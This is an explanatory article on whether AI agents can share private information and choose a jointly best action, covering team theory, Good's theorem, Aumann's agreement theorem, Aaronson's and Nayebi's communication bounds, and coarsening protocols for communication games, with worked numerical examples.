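# Can AI agents pool what they know and choose the action that is best for all of them?

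## What pooling information and choosing jointly requires

An AI agent is a system that receives information, holds beliefs and chooses actions or messages. Agents working on the same problem seldom know the same things. One may have read the contract and another the accounts. An agent's private information is the facts it has that the others lack until it reports them. A natural proposal is for the agents to share what they know, compute the course of action with the highest total utility, and carry it out. Economists have long considered the same idea for whole economies. Arrow (1982) wrote in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that if sending information cost nothing, there would be no reason not to send all of it to one place and "compute at one stroke the optimum allocation of resources".

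A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers it, including under risk. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Expected utility theory holds that an agent ought to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it has rivals. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards.

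### A convoy with three routes

A convoy has to cross a river. The bridge brings a payoff of 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. The tunnel brings 8 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and a long detour always brings 4. The bridge and the tunnel are each open with probability 1/2, independently. Agent 1 knows the state of the bridge, agent 2 knows the state of the tunnel, and both only want the convoy to do well.

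| Who decides | Best rule | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no information | Take the bridge | 5 |
| Agent 2 alone | Tunnel if open, otherwise bridge | 6.5 |
| Agent 1 alone | Bridge if open, otherwise detour | 7 |
| Both, after pooling | Bridge if open, otherwise tunnel if open, otherwise detour | 8 |

The 8 is the average over four equally likely cases. The bridge is open in two of them (10 each), only the tunnel is open in one (8), and both are closed in one (4). This average is also the full-information benchmark, the result that one decision maker with all the agents' facts would achieve, so no arrangement between the two agents can beat it.

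Agent 2's report is worth exactly 1 to agent 1, all of it from the days when the bridge is closed. On those days the report raises the expected payoff from 4 to 6. On other days the convoy takes the bridge whatever agent 2 has seen. So the agents could adopt a protocol (a rule for who sends which message when, and who decides) under which agent 1 asks about the tunnel only when the bridge is closed, and still reach 8.

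### Why free information cannot hurt a single decision maker

In the convoy, each extra fact raised the payoff or left it unchanged. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, free evidence cannot lower the highest expected utility an ideal decision maker can achieve. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this result in a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

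In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms reduces the short proof to the order of two operations. For agent 1's fact about the bridge, we multiply the probability of each possible finding by the expected payoff of each route given that finding.

| | Bridge | Tunnel | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Bridge closed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 4 |

A decision maker who chooses without looking has to stay in one column. It adds up each column first and then takes the largest total, which is 5. A decision maker who looks first takes the largest entry in each row and then adds, which gives 5 + 2 = 7. If $g(k,j)$ is the entry for finding $k$ and action $j$, the general statement is

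$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j),$$

because whoever chooses row by row is free to choose the same column every time. The two sides are equal only when one column is at least as good as the others in every row, in other words when no finding would give a reason to change the choice.

That freedom to ignore the evidence matters. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that, under a cautious decision rule, free information can have negative value for an agent that has to act on the signal. The convoy is a simple example of the same problem. An order to take the tunnel whenever agent 2 reports it open, and the detour whenever agent 2 reports it closed, yields 6, but agent 1 would have earned 7 by ignoring agent 2.

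Skyrms makes the other assumptions explicit. The inquiry must cost nothing and must not change the facts being investigated, as lighting a match to check that it is dry does. The decision maker must also expect to update correctly and then choose the best action. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list further conditions on the prior and on the independence of states from acts. They also cite Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that acquiring information can reduce welfare when others respond to it.

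In many games between several players, having more information leaves a player worse off. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that where moving first is an advantage, the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. Suppose two drivers reach a one-lane road from opposite ends. A driver who sees that the other has already entered has to wait, but a driver who obviously could not see might have got through first, with the other waiting instead. Good's theorem therefore gives a group no guarantee as long as its members play against one another. Pooling information and choosing jointly is attractive because the group would then act as one decision maker, to which the theorem does apply.

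### The theory of teams

The theory of groups like the convoy's two agents dates from the 1950s. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) proposed to begin the scientific study of organisations with "a particularly simple form of organization which we call a team". His 1972 book with Roy Radner is the standard treatment. Radner (2018) defines a team in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as a group of decision makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

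Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, writes the team problem in one line. The world is in some state $s$, with probability $p(s)$. Agent $i$ observes $\eta_i(s)$, which is usually only a part of the state, and follows a decision rule $\delta_i$ that turns observations into actions. The task is to choose all the rules together, in advance, so as to maximise

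$$\sum_s p(s)\,u\big(s,\ \delta_1(\eta_1(s)),\ \dots,\ \delta_N(\eta_N(s))\big).$$

All agents share one $p$ and one $u$. Sharing $p$ means having a common prior, so the agents are assumed to start from the same probabilities and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Varaiya calls this assumption "crucial for the theory".

In Arrow's example of a team that does not pool information, several managers each know the supply of one resource. A joint product needs equal amounts of all the resources, so output equals the smallest contribution, and whatever a manager holds back earns a smaller sum elsewhere. With complete information, every manager would contribute an amount equal to the smallest supply. Arrow shows that when managers know only their own supply, the best rule is for each to contribute everything up to a common ceiling and hold back the rest.

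Suppose that there are two managers, that their supplies are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a unit held back earns 0.25. Arrow's formula then sets the ceiling at 0.5. The team expects about 0.354 with this ceiling, 0.333 if both managers simply contribute everything, and 0.417 with complete information. Complete information therefore adds about 0.06 to what the team expects under the ceiling rule, and that is the most the team should pay for full communication. Arrow recalls that Marschak introduced the theory precisely to bring the cost of information into the calculation. Its founders used complete pooling as a standard of comparison and considered it often too expensive to carry out.

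### One owner or several

Early researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of problem solving by many programs at once, generally treated agents as a team. According to *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985), virtually all of them gave their agents identical or non-conflicting goals and assumed the agents would share data and carry out one another's requests. The paper named this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. In its framework, each agent has its own payoffs and announces which joint moves it would accept, and a deal is one that every agent accepts.

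In their 1993 lecture *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin distinguished systems by who designs them. In distributed problem solving, a single body can set every agent's preferences at design time, so a designer who finds that sharing information helps the whole system can build it in. In what they called multi-agent systems, the preferences come from different designers, and an agent will share information only if it has a good reason to. According to the textbook slides *Working Together*, we can safely assume that agents are benevolent if we own the whole system, but not if they represent different people or organisations. The assumption is unsafe in many encounters where people would like agents to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Systems* (Gal and Grosz, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle, which shares no destination with the drivers and pedestrians around it and does not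 form a team with them.

For agents with different utility functions, "best for all of them" needs a definition. The usual candidate is a weighted sum. If $U_i(a)$ is agent $i$'s expected utility from action $a$, the group chooses the action that maximises

$$W(a) = w_1U_1(a) + \dots + w_nU_n(a),$$

and equal weights give the plain total. A rule of this kind, which combines several utilities into one number to be maximised, is a welfare function. Its appeal is that with positive weights the result is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one agent without being worse for another; any such alternative would have had a higher sum.

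Many choices can be Pareto optimal, though, and the choice among them depends on how much weight each owner gets. Suppose the bridge and tunnel are both open and the convoy now has two owners, who value the bridge at 10 and 3, the tunnel at 8 and 6, and the detour at 4 each. With equal weights, the totals are 13, 14 and 8, so the tunnel wins. If the first owner gets double weight, the bridge wins, 23 to 22. The bridge and the tunnel are both Pareto optimal, but the detour is not, because the tunnel is better for both owners.

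### Five requirements

A group needs five things before it can pool what its members know and choose the action that is best for all of them. A team has some of these by definition, but agents with different owners may lack all five.

1. The agents reveal the relevant facts. Each has to recognise which of its facts matter, have the means to send them and have no motive to hide or distort them. Agreement is a poor check, since two agents can settle on the same probability and still leave facts unshared. A common goal is not enough either. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, gave eight language models decisions based on legal, financial, medical and software documents, and picked out for each decision a minimal set of facts that suffices for the right answer. The success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when a team held those facts in pieces than when one model had them all.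 It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in the source documents.

2. The agents combine their beliefs. With a common prior this follows from the sharing of facts, because everyone who updates correctly on the same evidence arrives at the same posterior. Without one it does not. Suppose that the bridge is closed and nobody has looked at the tunnel. Agent 1 thinks it open with probability 0.6 and so values it at 4.8, while agent 2 says 0.4 and values it at 3.2. One prefers the tunnel and the other the detour, although they want the same thing and have hidden nothing. The group needs a rule for whose probabilities go into the expectation.

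3. The agents put their utilities on one scale. Members of a team have a single utility function and can skip this step. For everyone else the sum $W$ presupposes an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one agent gains more from an outcome than another does, and the agents' utility functions do not supply it, because their units are arbitrary.

4. Somebody computes the best action. For the convoy this is trivial. It becomes hard when agents must act separately on what each has seen, since one then has to search over whole decision rules. An agent with ten possible observations and two actions has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rules, and two such agents have about a million pairs. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) relies on the fact that this two-agent problem is NP-hard even with two actions each, so that no known method solves every large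 case efficiently. Pooling helps a great deal here. Once both observations are on the table there are only 100 combinations, with four pairs of actions to compare in each. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, found a similar effect for teams that act over many steps. Without communication the planning problem is NEXP-complete, among the hardest whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Free communication brings it down to PSPACE-complete, among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. That is still far from easy.

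5. The agents carry out the plan. Even a team needs its members to be predictable. Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions*, argues that all coordination comes down to commitments, which are pledges to follow a course of action, and conventions for when an agent should reconsider them. Separate owners add a motive to defect. In the convoy with two owners the total favours the tunnel, but if the first owner's agent is driving, it gains 2 by turning off towards the bridge. Rosenschein and Genesereth avoided this difficulty by stipulating that promises bind.

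## Two agents exchange estimates until they agree

An agent trained on millions of documents cannot list every fact in them that is relevant to a question, but it can give a probability. Two such agents could exchange estimates instead of facts, each treating the other's estimate as evidence about what the other has seen. Work on this procedure goes back to a four-page paper on why it must end in agreement.

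### Aumann's theorem

Something is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the agents have seen quite different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

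The proof starts from a list of possible states of the world. An agent's evidence rules out some of them and leaves a set of states that the agent cannot tell apart, called a cell. Each agent's possible cells cover the list without overlapping. Let $P$ be the smallest set of states that the two agents commonly know to contain the true one. $P$ consists of whole cells of agent 1, say $P_1, P_2, \dots$. If it is common knowledge that agent 1's probability for event $A$ is $q_1$, then agent 1 would hold $q_1$ in each of these cells, so $p(A \cap P_j) = q_1\,p(P_j)$ for each $j$. Adding over the cells gives $p(A \cap P) = q_1\,p(P)$. $P$ also consists of whole cells of agent 2, so if agent 2's probability $q_2$ is common knowledge too, the same addition gives $p(A \cap P) = q_2\,p(P)$. Hence $q_1 = q_2$.

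Aumann called this result mathematically trivial given the framework. The result is strong because it assumes a lot. Both agents use the same $p$, and each knows that the other does. Both update by the rules of probability and only on true information, and each can count on the other to do so. Each also knows which cell the other would be in for every possible state. Aumann argues that this last assumption does not make the result less general, since a full description of a state includes what each agent learns in it.

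In Aumann's simplest illustration, two people think every bias of a coin equally likely, and each sees one toss. The one who sees heads estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails estimates it at 1/3. When they share these estimates, each can infer what the other saw, so both revise to 1/2. Reaching agreement is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other saw, because an estimate of 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads and a tail. The two would then have to keep exchanging revised estimates until they match.

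### A conversation in four messages

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if two agents have a common prior and information partitions with finitely many cells, and they take turns announcing their current posteriors, they reach the same posterior after finitely many messages.

Another of Aumann's examples has four equally likely states, and event $A$ holds in states 1 and 4. Agent 1 learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Agent 2 learns only whether the state is 4. The true state is 1.

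| Message | Probability of $A$ | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | Nothing, because agent 1 would start with 1/2 in every state |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | The state is not 4 |
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | The state is not 3, where agent 1 would now have said 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | Nothing more |

Both agents are left with states 1 and 2, as they would be if they had told each other everything. The third message changes agent 2's mind, even though agent 1 only repeats its first number in it.

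Aumann used the example to show why the theorem requires common knowledge. Before anyone speaks, agent 1 can work out that agent 2's estimate is 1/3, and agent 2 can work out that agent 1's is 1/2. They know each other's estimates and still disagree. But agent 2's estimate is not common knowledge, because agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows it. Agent 2 cannot rule out state 3, where agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

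An apparent deadlock therefore doesn't mean the conversation is over. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that, for any number of steps $n$, in some cases both agents repeat the same conflicting estimates for $n-1$ steps and then agree at step $n$.

### How many messages it takes

Finitely many messages could still be far too many. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that this explains why honest, rational people disagree, and ended by proving the opposite. Two agents want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, and it is enough for them to come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a common prior, they need at most

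$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ that is 1,000. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the bound is the same whether the agents know ten facts or ten billion.

In Aaronson's example, Bob and Alice are ideal reasoners. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Bob now has her conclusion plus some facts of his own, and from her point of view, the shifts from 90% that those facts might cause average out to zero.

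One agent announces an estimate $a$, and the other forms an estimate $b$ after hearing it. Because $b$ averages out to $a$, the mean of $b^2$ exceeds the mean of $a^2$ by exactly the mean of $(b-a)^2$. As long as the two estimates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, each message therefore raises the mean square by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. An estimate between 0 and 1 has a mean square of at most 1, so the estimates can keep differing this much for at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

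The messages can also be short. Aaronson imagines an outsider who hears the conversation but has no facts of its own. Each agent sends only "high", "low" or "medium", according to how its estimate compares with the outsider's. This takes two bits per message and keeps the bound at the same order of magnitude, though the constant in the proof rises to about 3,000. Aaronson also constructed cases in which repeated announcements take nearly $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages, but a better protocol needs only one short message from each side.

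The probability $1-\delta$ is calculated from the agents' common prior, so the theorem implies only that both agents expect to agree when they start talking. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the states that occur may be ones in which they fail to agree.

### Agreement without the answer

Two agents each see a different fair coin and estimate the probability that the coins match. Whatever each agent sees, its estimate is 1/2. Both say 1/2 and their estimates are common knowledge, so they agree immediately, even though their two observations together would settle the question. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses this example to show that Aaronson's bound limits the time to agreement but doesn't determine what the agents agree on.

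Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew of such cases and proved that they are rare. With randomly chosen probabilities, a single exchange of estimates takes the agents, with probability 1, to the posterior they would have reached by sharing their facts. A LessWrong review of their paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, explains why with two dice. If the dice are fair, each player puts the chance of a match at 1/6 whatever they rolled, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate. If the six faces instead have slightly different probabilities, from 16.4% to 17.0%, a player who rolls a six says 17.0%, and the other player can infer the roll from that estimate.

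This trick helps little in practice, because it works only if the agents announce exact numbers and the listener knows the dice precisely enough to decode them. If the agents round to whole percentages, at least four of the six faces lead to the same announcement of 17%.

The same review describes a case in which two agents agree without pooling everything they know. A coin is biased to land on one side, either heads or tails, 90% of the time, and someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, picked at random, and neither knows whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both start out 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces her estimate, Benjamin moves to about 94%, because she may have seen the same flip or a different one. They both settle on that figure. Had they said which flips they saw, they would have ended at 90% if they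 saw the same flip, or almost 99% if they saw different ones.

Frongillo and colleagues show that agents that nearly agree are also near the full-information benchmark if their facts are substitutes in every situation the conversation might leave open. Facts are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. The two coins in the coin example are complements, because learning the second reduces the expected squared error by 1/4 for an agent that knows the first, and by nothing for an agent that does not. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) has a related theorem for signals that are independent once the answer is fixed, such as readings from two noisy sensors pointed at the same bridge.

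Many of the facts a group would want to pool are complements. Suppose one agent has read in a loan contract that the firm's debt may not exceed 50 million, and another has read in the accounts that the debt is 60 million. Neither agent can tell much about a breach from its own fact alone. They have to exchange the facts themselves, not just their estimates. How much utility they lose by stopping once their estimates agree depends on the decision.

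### When the agents start from different priors

Agents that learned from different data, or by different methods, may have no common prior. Aumann's proof then fails at the last line, because the two sums use different $p$'s. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much agents must communicate to agree without a common prior.

Nayebi's setting has $N$ agents, some of them possibly human, and $M$ objectives. An objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ states. The agents succeed if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair agrees to within $\varepsilon$ on the expected value of every objective. Each agent has its own prior over the states. The distance $\nu$ between two priors is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For example, if one agent gives a tunnel a 0.6 probability of being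 open and another gives it 0.4, their priors differ by 0.2 on "open" and 0.2 on "closed", so $\nu = 0.4$.

The agents take the objectives one at a time. They announce their expectations until the beliefs they have left could all have come from a single prior. Then they adopt that prior and finish with Aaronson's procedure. Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is

$$O\!\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right),$$

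where the $O$ means "up to a constant factor". One can reconstruct the first term by counting. A message that surprises an agent splits one of its cells. With $D$ states, each agent's cells can split at most $D-1$ times, and a surprise may need on the order of $N$ messages to reach the agent concerned if the agents stand in a ring. That makes $N^2D$ per objective.

With two agents, one objective, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, and a world described by 20 yes-or-no facts (about a million states), the first term is about 4 million and the second about 1.3 million if the constants are set to 1. With 40 facts, the first term rises to over 4 trillion and the second does not change. The second term is larger than necessary because Nayebi uses a bound for $N$ agents that grows with $1/\delta^2$, while Aaronson's introduction gives one that grows with $1/\delta$. With Aaronson's bound, the same steps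 reduce the second term to $M^2N^5/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, or 32,000 in this example.

Nayebi first posted the paper in February 2025 as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. That version had the same upper bound but only one lower bound, and different figures for agents with limited computation. The present title dates from November 2025, and Nayebi's slides for a June 2026 talk present the later version's results. The later version gives the following lower bounds on the number of bits, again up to constant factors:

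| Which protocols | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| All | $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | $MN^2(\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
| Those that first establish a common prior, using messages that shift the odds only gradually | $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ |

Nayebi's proof of the upper bound has a gap. It assumes that while two agents disagree, some message will soon surprise one of them. Aumann's theorem justifies this assumption if the agents have a common prior, but agents with different priors can disagree about things on which nobody has evidence. In the convoy example, one agent gave the tunnel 0.6 and the other gave it 0.4 when neither had looked, and they could repeat those numbers forever without learning anything.

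Exchanging estimates can also leave decisive facts hidden. In the two-coin example, suppose agent 1 still thinks the coins are fair and independent, while agent 2 thinks they match with probability 0.9 whichever way its own coin landed. Whatever they see, agent 1 says 1/2 and agent 2 says 0.9. If each knows the other's prior, neither estimate is a surprise, and the difference of 0.4 never shrinks. The agents could remove it by each sending one bit that says how its coin landed. The upper bound therefore covers only agents whose disagreements keep producing surprises until their remaining beliefs fit a common prior.

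### What the bounds imply for ordinary tasks

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, even for agents with unlimited computing power, but the lower bound that holds for all protocols is much lower than this suggests. If the constant is 1, the bound is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, for 1,000 objectives, 10 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, as when every state of the world needs its own objective.

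Commenters on Nayebi's own summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, raised a similar point. One argued that a model can acquire most of the necessary bits in pretraining, where 30 trillion tokens supply roughly $10^{15}$ bits. Nayebi replied that the bound applies no matter where the bits are acquired. The commenter agreed but added that some bits are far easier to acquire than others. The commenter's point seems more useful for agents that have to decide together, since two models trained largely on the same text would already agree on much before exchanging estimates.

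The factor $D$ is the more alarming part, but Nayebi's proof that it is necessary covers only protocols in which each bit changes the odds between any two states by a limited factor. A plain report of fact can exceed any such limit. An honest agent reports that the bridge is closed only when it is closed, so the report rules out every state in which the bridge is open and changes the odds by an infinite factor. If two agents together know 40 yes-or-no facts that determine the state, they can send those facts in 40 bits. The factor $D$ remains a concern for agents whose knowledge is stored in trained weights, because nobody can extract a list of facts from the weights for them to send.

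Limited computation seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of messages. An ideal agent interprets a message by working out in which states the other agent would have sent it. An agent that can only sample states has to simulate the other's reasoning, including the other's simulation of the first agent's reasoning, and the work multiplies with each message. In Nayebi's analysis, every step has at least $40/\varepsilon$ branches. For two agents with a common prior, one objective and $\varepsilon = \delta = 1/2$, the bound is about $10^{10^{13.28}}$ sampling and evaluation steps, a number with about 19 trillion digits.

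That figure is an upper bound for one procedure, and agents can agree without that much computation. Two agents that always say 1/2 would meet the same standard without communicating. The procedure needs so much computation because it imitates ideal reasoners so closely that an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the difference. Aaronson's earlier version takes time exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. He called it impractical and expected considerable improvements.

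Noise in the messages is a smaller problem. Aaronson's agents add noise on purpose, because otherwise they would have to compute an estimate exactly when it lies on the border between two messages. With unlimited computation and a common prior, they still agree after on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages. But Nayebi found that the proof depends on the form of the noise and does not work with uniform noise.

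Rare events are hard for any agent that learns by sampling. Nayebi shows that if two priors differ by $\nu$, the agents may need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before they can send a first useful message, so a difference that shows up in one case in a million takes about a million samples to find. Nayebi gets a number of samples exponential in $D$ by letting $\nu$ shrink exponentially with $D$. But a difference of $\nu$ changes the overall expectation of an objective between 0 and 1 by at most $\nu$, so agents that care about average performance can ignore such a small difference. They cannot ignore it if the rare event is the one that matters, such as a catastrophic failure, which is the case Nayebi has in mind.

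Some kinds of structure let agents agree in few rounds. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a track record. A model and a doctor discuss a new case every day and see the outcome afterwards. The model is calibrated in the required sense if the outcome occurs on 70% of the days on which the model says 0.7 just after the doctor has said 0.5, and likewise for every other pair of numbers and for the doctor's replies. Standard algorithms can adjust any model to satisfy this. Given enough days, the two come within $\varepsilon$ of each other on all but a fraction $\delta$ of them, after at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds. This is Aaronson's bound without the common prior, and on those days the final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones.

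Agreeing on an action takes even fewer rounds. If both parties use the same utility function and only name the action they think best, Collina and colleagues need $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, however many outcomes are possible. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that means 100 rounds instead of 1,000. All this requires many similar cases with known outcomes, which a group facing a single decision does not have. Agreement also does not guarantee that the agents have pooled what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) addresses this problem and notes that the earlier theorems do not. For example, suppose two agents each see one of two fair coins and estimate the probability that the coins match. If both say 1/2 every day, they agree and are perfectly calibrated, but they never find out whether the coins match.

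Aaronson's bound on the number of messages also depends on how the agents are connected. For $N$ agents, it is proportional to $Nd^2$, where $d$ is the largest number of steps between any two of them. In a ring, $d$ grows with $N$, so the bound grows like $N^3$. If every agent talks only to one central agent, $d$ is 2 and the bound grows like $N$.

### Whether rational agents should share a prior

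The game theorist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people's probabilities should differ only where their information differs. On this view, a lack of common priors is a defect that agents should fix when they notice it. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. He did not think the evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

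Aaronson defends common priors by arguing that if two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, perhaps their schooling. In that case they had the same prior before school, and the apparent difference in priors was really a difference in experience. Following the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, Aaronson extends the argument to genes and asks how much people should trust an opinion if different genes would have given them the opposite one. For two AI models, the earliest difference might be the random numbers that set their initial weights. Those numbers are not evidence about bridges or tunnels, so learning that a model's opinion depended on them would be a reason to doubt that opinion.

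The argument gives an agent a stronger reason to doubt its own prior than to adopt any particular replacement. The agent could average the priors it might have had, but two agents can disagree about how to weight them. Even if they shared a prior, they could both be wrong. Two copies of one model come closer to Aumann's assumption of a common prior than any two people do, but they also have all their errors in common.

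Shared experience does not always remove the difference. Suppose a sensor reports on the tunnel, and both agents begin at even odds that it is open. Agent 1 thinks the sensor is right 80% of the time. Agent 2 thinks someone has wired it backwards, so that it is right only 20% of the time. Each report of "open" multiplies agent 1's odds by four and divides agent 2's by four. After five such reports, agent 1 is 99.9% sure the tunnel is open and agent 2 is 99.9% sure it is closed, although they have seen the same data. Sending someone to look would settle the matter, and a few such checks would also show them how the sensor is wired, provided neither had ruled out being wrong about it. If they have to choose a route before anyone can look, they will choose with different beliefs.

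## Messages designed to produce a good decision

Two agents that exchange estimates can reach agreement without sharing the facts that would settle the question. If they know in advance which decision depends on their facts, they can choose their messages to suit that decision. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, study how short such messages can be and how hard they are to find.

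### The communication game

In their communication game, two agents each receive an observation. The observations may be correlated, and everyone knows how likely each pair is (a common prior). The agents exchange bits, and then a third party, who hears the messages but has no observation of its own, chooses an action. All three receive the same reward, which depends on the action and the two observations. This makes it a team problem, in which nobody has a reason to lie. The third party is there mainly to simplify the mathematics. One of the two agents could make the decision instead and tell the third party which action it chose, which adds only two bits when there are four actions.

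This is a small case of one of their examples, retold with files. Two agents each hold a copy of a file that has four versions, and the copies are never more than one version apart. The third party has to say whether the copies are the same. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The table gives the right answer and the probability for each pair of versions.

| | Agent 2: version 1 | Agent 2: version 2 | Agent 2: version 3 | Agent 2: version 4 |
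|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: version 1 | same, 1/8 | different, 1/12 | never occurs | never occurs |
| Agent 1: version 2 | different, 1/12 | same, 1/8 | different, 1/12 | never occurs |
| Agent 1: version 3 | never occurs | different, 1/12 | same, 1/8 | different, 1/12 |
| Agent 1: version 4 | never occurs | never occurs | different, 1/12 | same, 1/8 |

The communication complexity $CC_\alpha$ of a game is the number of bits in the shortest protocol that reaches an expected reward of $\alpha$. $CC$ without the subscript is the communication complexity when $\alpha$ is the highest possible expected reward, the full-information benchmark.

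With no messages, the third party can only guess, and its expected reward is 1/2. With one bit, agent 1 can say whether it holds an end version (1 or 4) or a middle one. The third party does best to guess "same" for an end version and "different" for a middle one, which raises the expected reward to 7/12. With two bits, each agent can say whether its version number is odd or even. Because the copies are at most one version apart, they are the same exactly when both numbers are odd or both even, so the third party is always right. Hence $CC_{1/2} = 0$, $CC_{7/12} = 1$ and $CC = 2$. Two bits would still be enough with a million versions, whereas each agent would need 20 bits to name its version.

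### Finding a short protocol

A short protocol can exist but be hard to find. Designing a one-bit message for an agent with 100 possible observations means choosing which observations it sends a 1 for, and there are about $10^{30}$ ways to do so. Picking one of these at random is almost useless. Bedaywi and colleagues describe games with a million observations in which agents earn 1 with the best one-bit message but at most 0.5007 on average with a random one, about as much as by guessing.

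The solution is to group the observations, and it relies on how protocols divide pairs of observations. A rectangle is a set of pairs that combines some of agent 1's observations with some of agent 2's in every possible way. A protocol of $k$ bits divides all the pairs into at most $2^k$ rectangles, and the third party takes the same action throughout each one. So to predict what a short protocol will earn, we only need to know roughly how much each action earns on each rectangle.

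The grouping procedure starts by treating all observations as alike, so that each action gets its average reward everywhere. It then looks for an action and a rectangle where these averages are far from the true rewards, counting the error in proportion to the rectangle's probability. If it finds an error above a threshold $\varepsilon$, it splits each agent's observations into those that belong to the rectangle and those that do not, and recomputes the averages within the new groups. It stops when it finds no such error. (Finding the very worst rectangle is intractable, but a known algorithm finds one that is at least a fixed fraction as bad.)

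In the file example, "same" starts with an average reward of 1/2 everywhere. But "same" is always right in the rectangle where both version numbers are even. This rectangle has probability 1/4, so its error is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and no rectangle has a larger error. The procedure stops once it has split both agents' versions into odd and even, because the averages then match the true rewards.

The number of splits is limited for the same reason as the number of messages in Aaronson's theorem. Each split raises the mean square of the averaged rewards by at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. If we scale the rewards suitably, this mean square cannot exceed 1, so the number of splits is at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, however many observations there are.

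For each split, each agent sends one bit to indicate which side its observation falls on. The third party then takes the action with the highest average reward for that combination of groups. A comparison with the best short protocol, which earns $\alpha$ with $CC_\alpha$ bits, shows why this works.

1. If we replace the true rewards by the averaged ones, the best short protocol loses at most $\varepsilon$ on each of its rectangles. It still earns at least $\alpha - \varepsilon 2^{CC_\alpha}$.
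2. Agents that report their groups convey everything that matters for the averaged rewards. Measured in those rewards, they earn at least as much as the best short protocol.
3. They earn exactly the same amount in true rewards, because their choice depends only on the groups and each average is the true average within its group.

To stay within $\delta$ of $\alpha$, we can set $\varepsilon = \delta/2^{CC_\alpha}$. A sharper argument gives a better bound when the number of actions $m$ is small. The number of bits is then at most

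$$O\!\left(\frac{2^{CC_\alpha}\,\min(m,\,2^{CC_\alpha})}{\delta^2}\right),$$

and the time to compute the protocol is polynomial in the number of observations, the number of actions and $1/\delta$.

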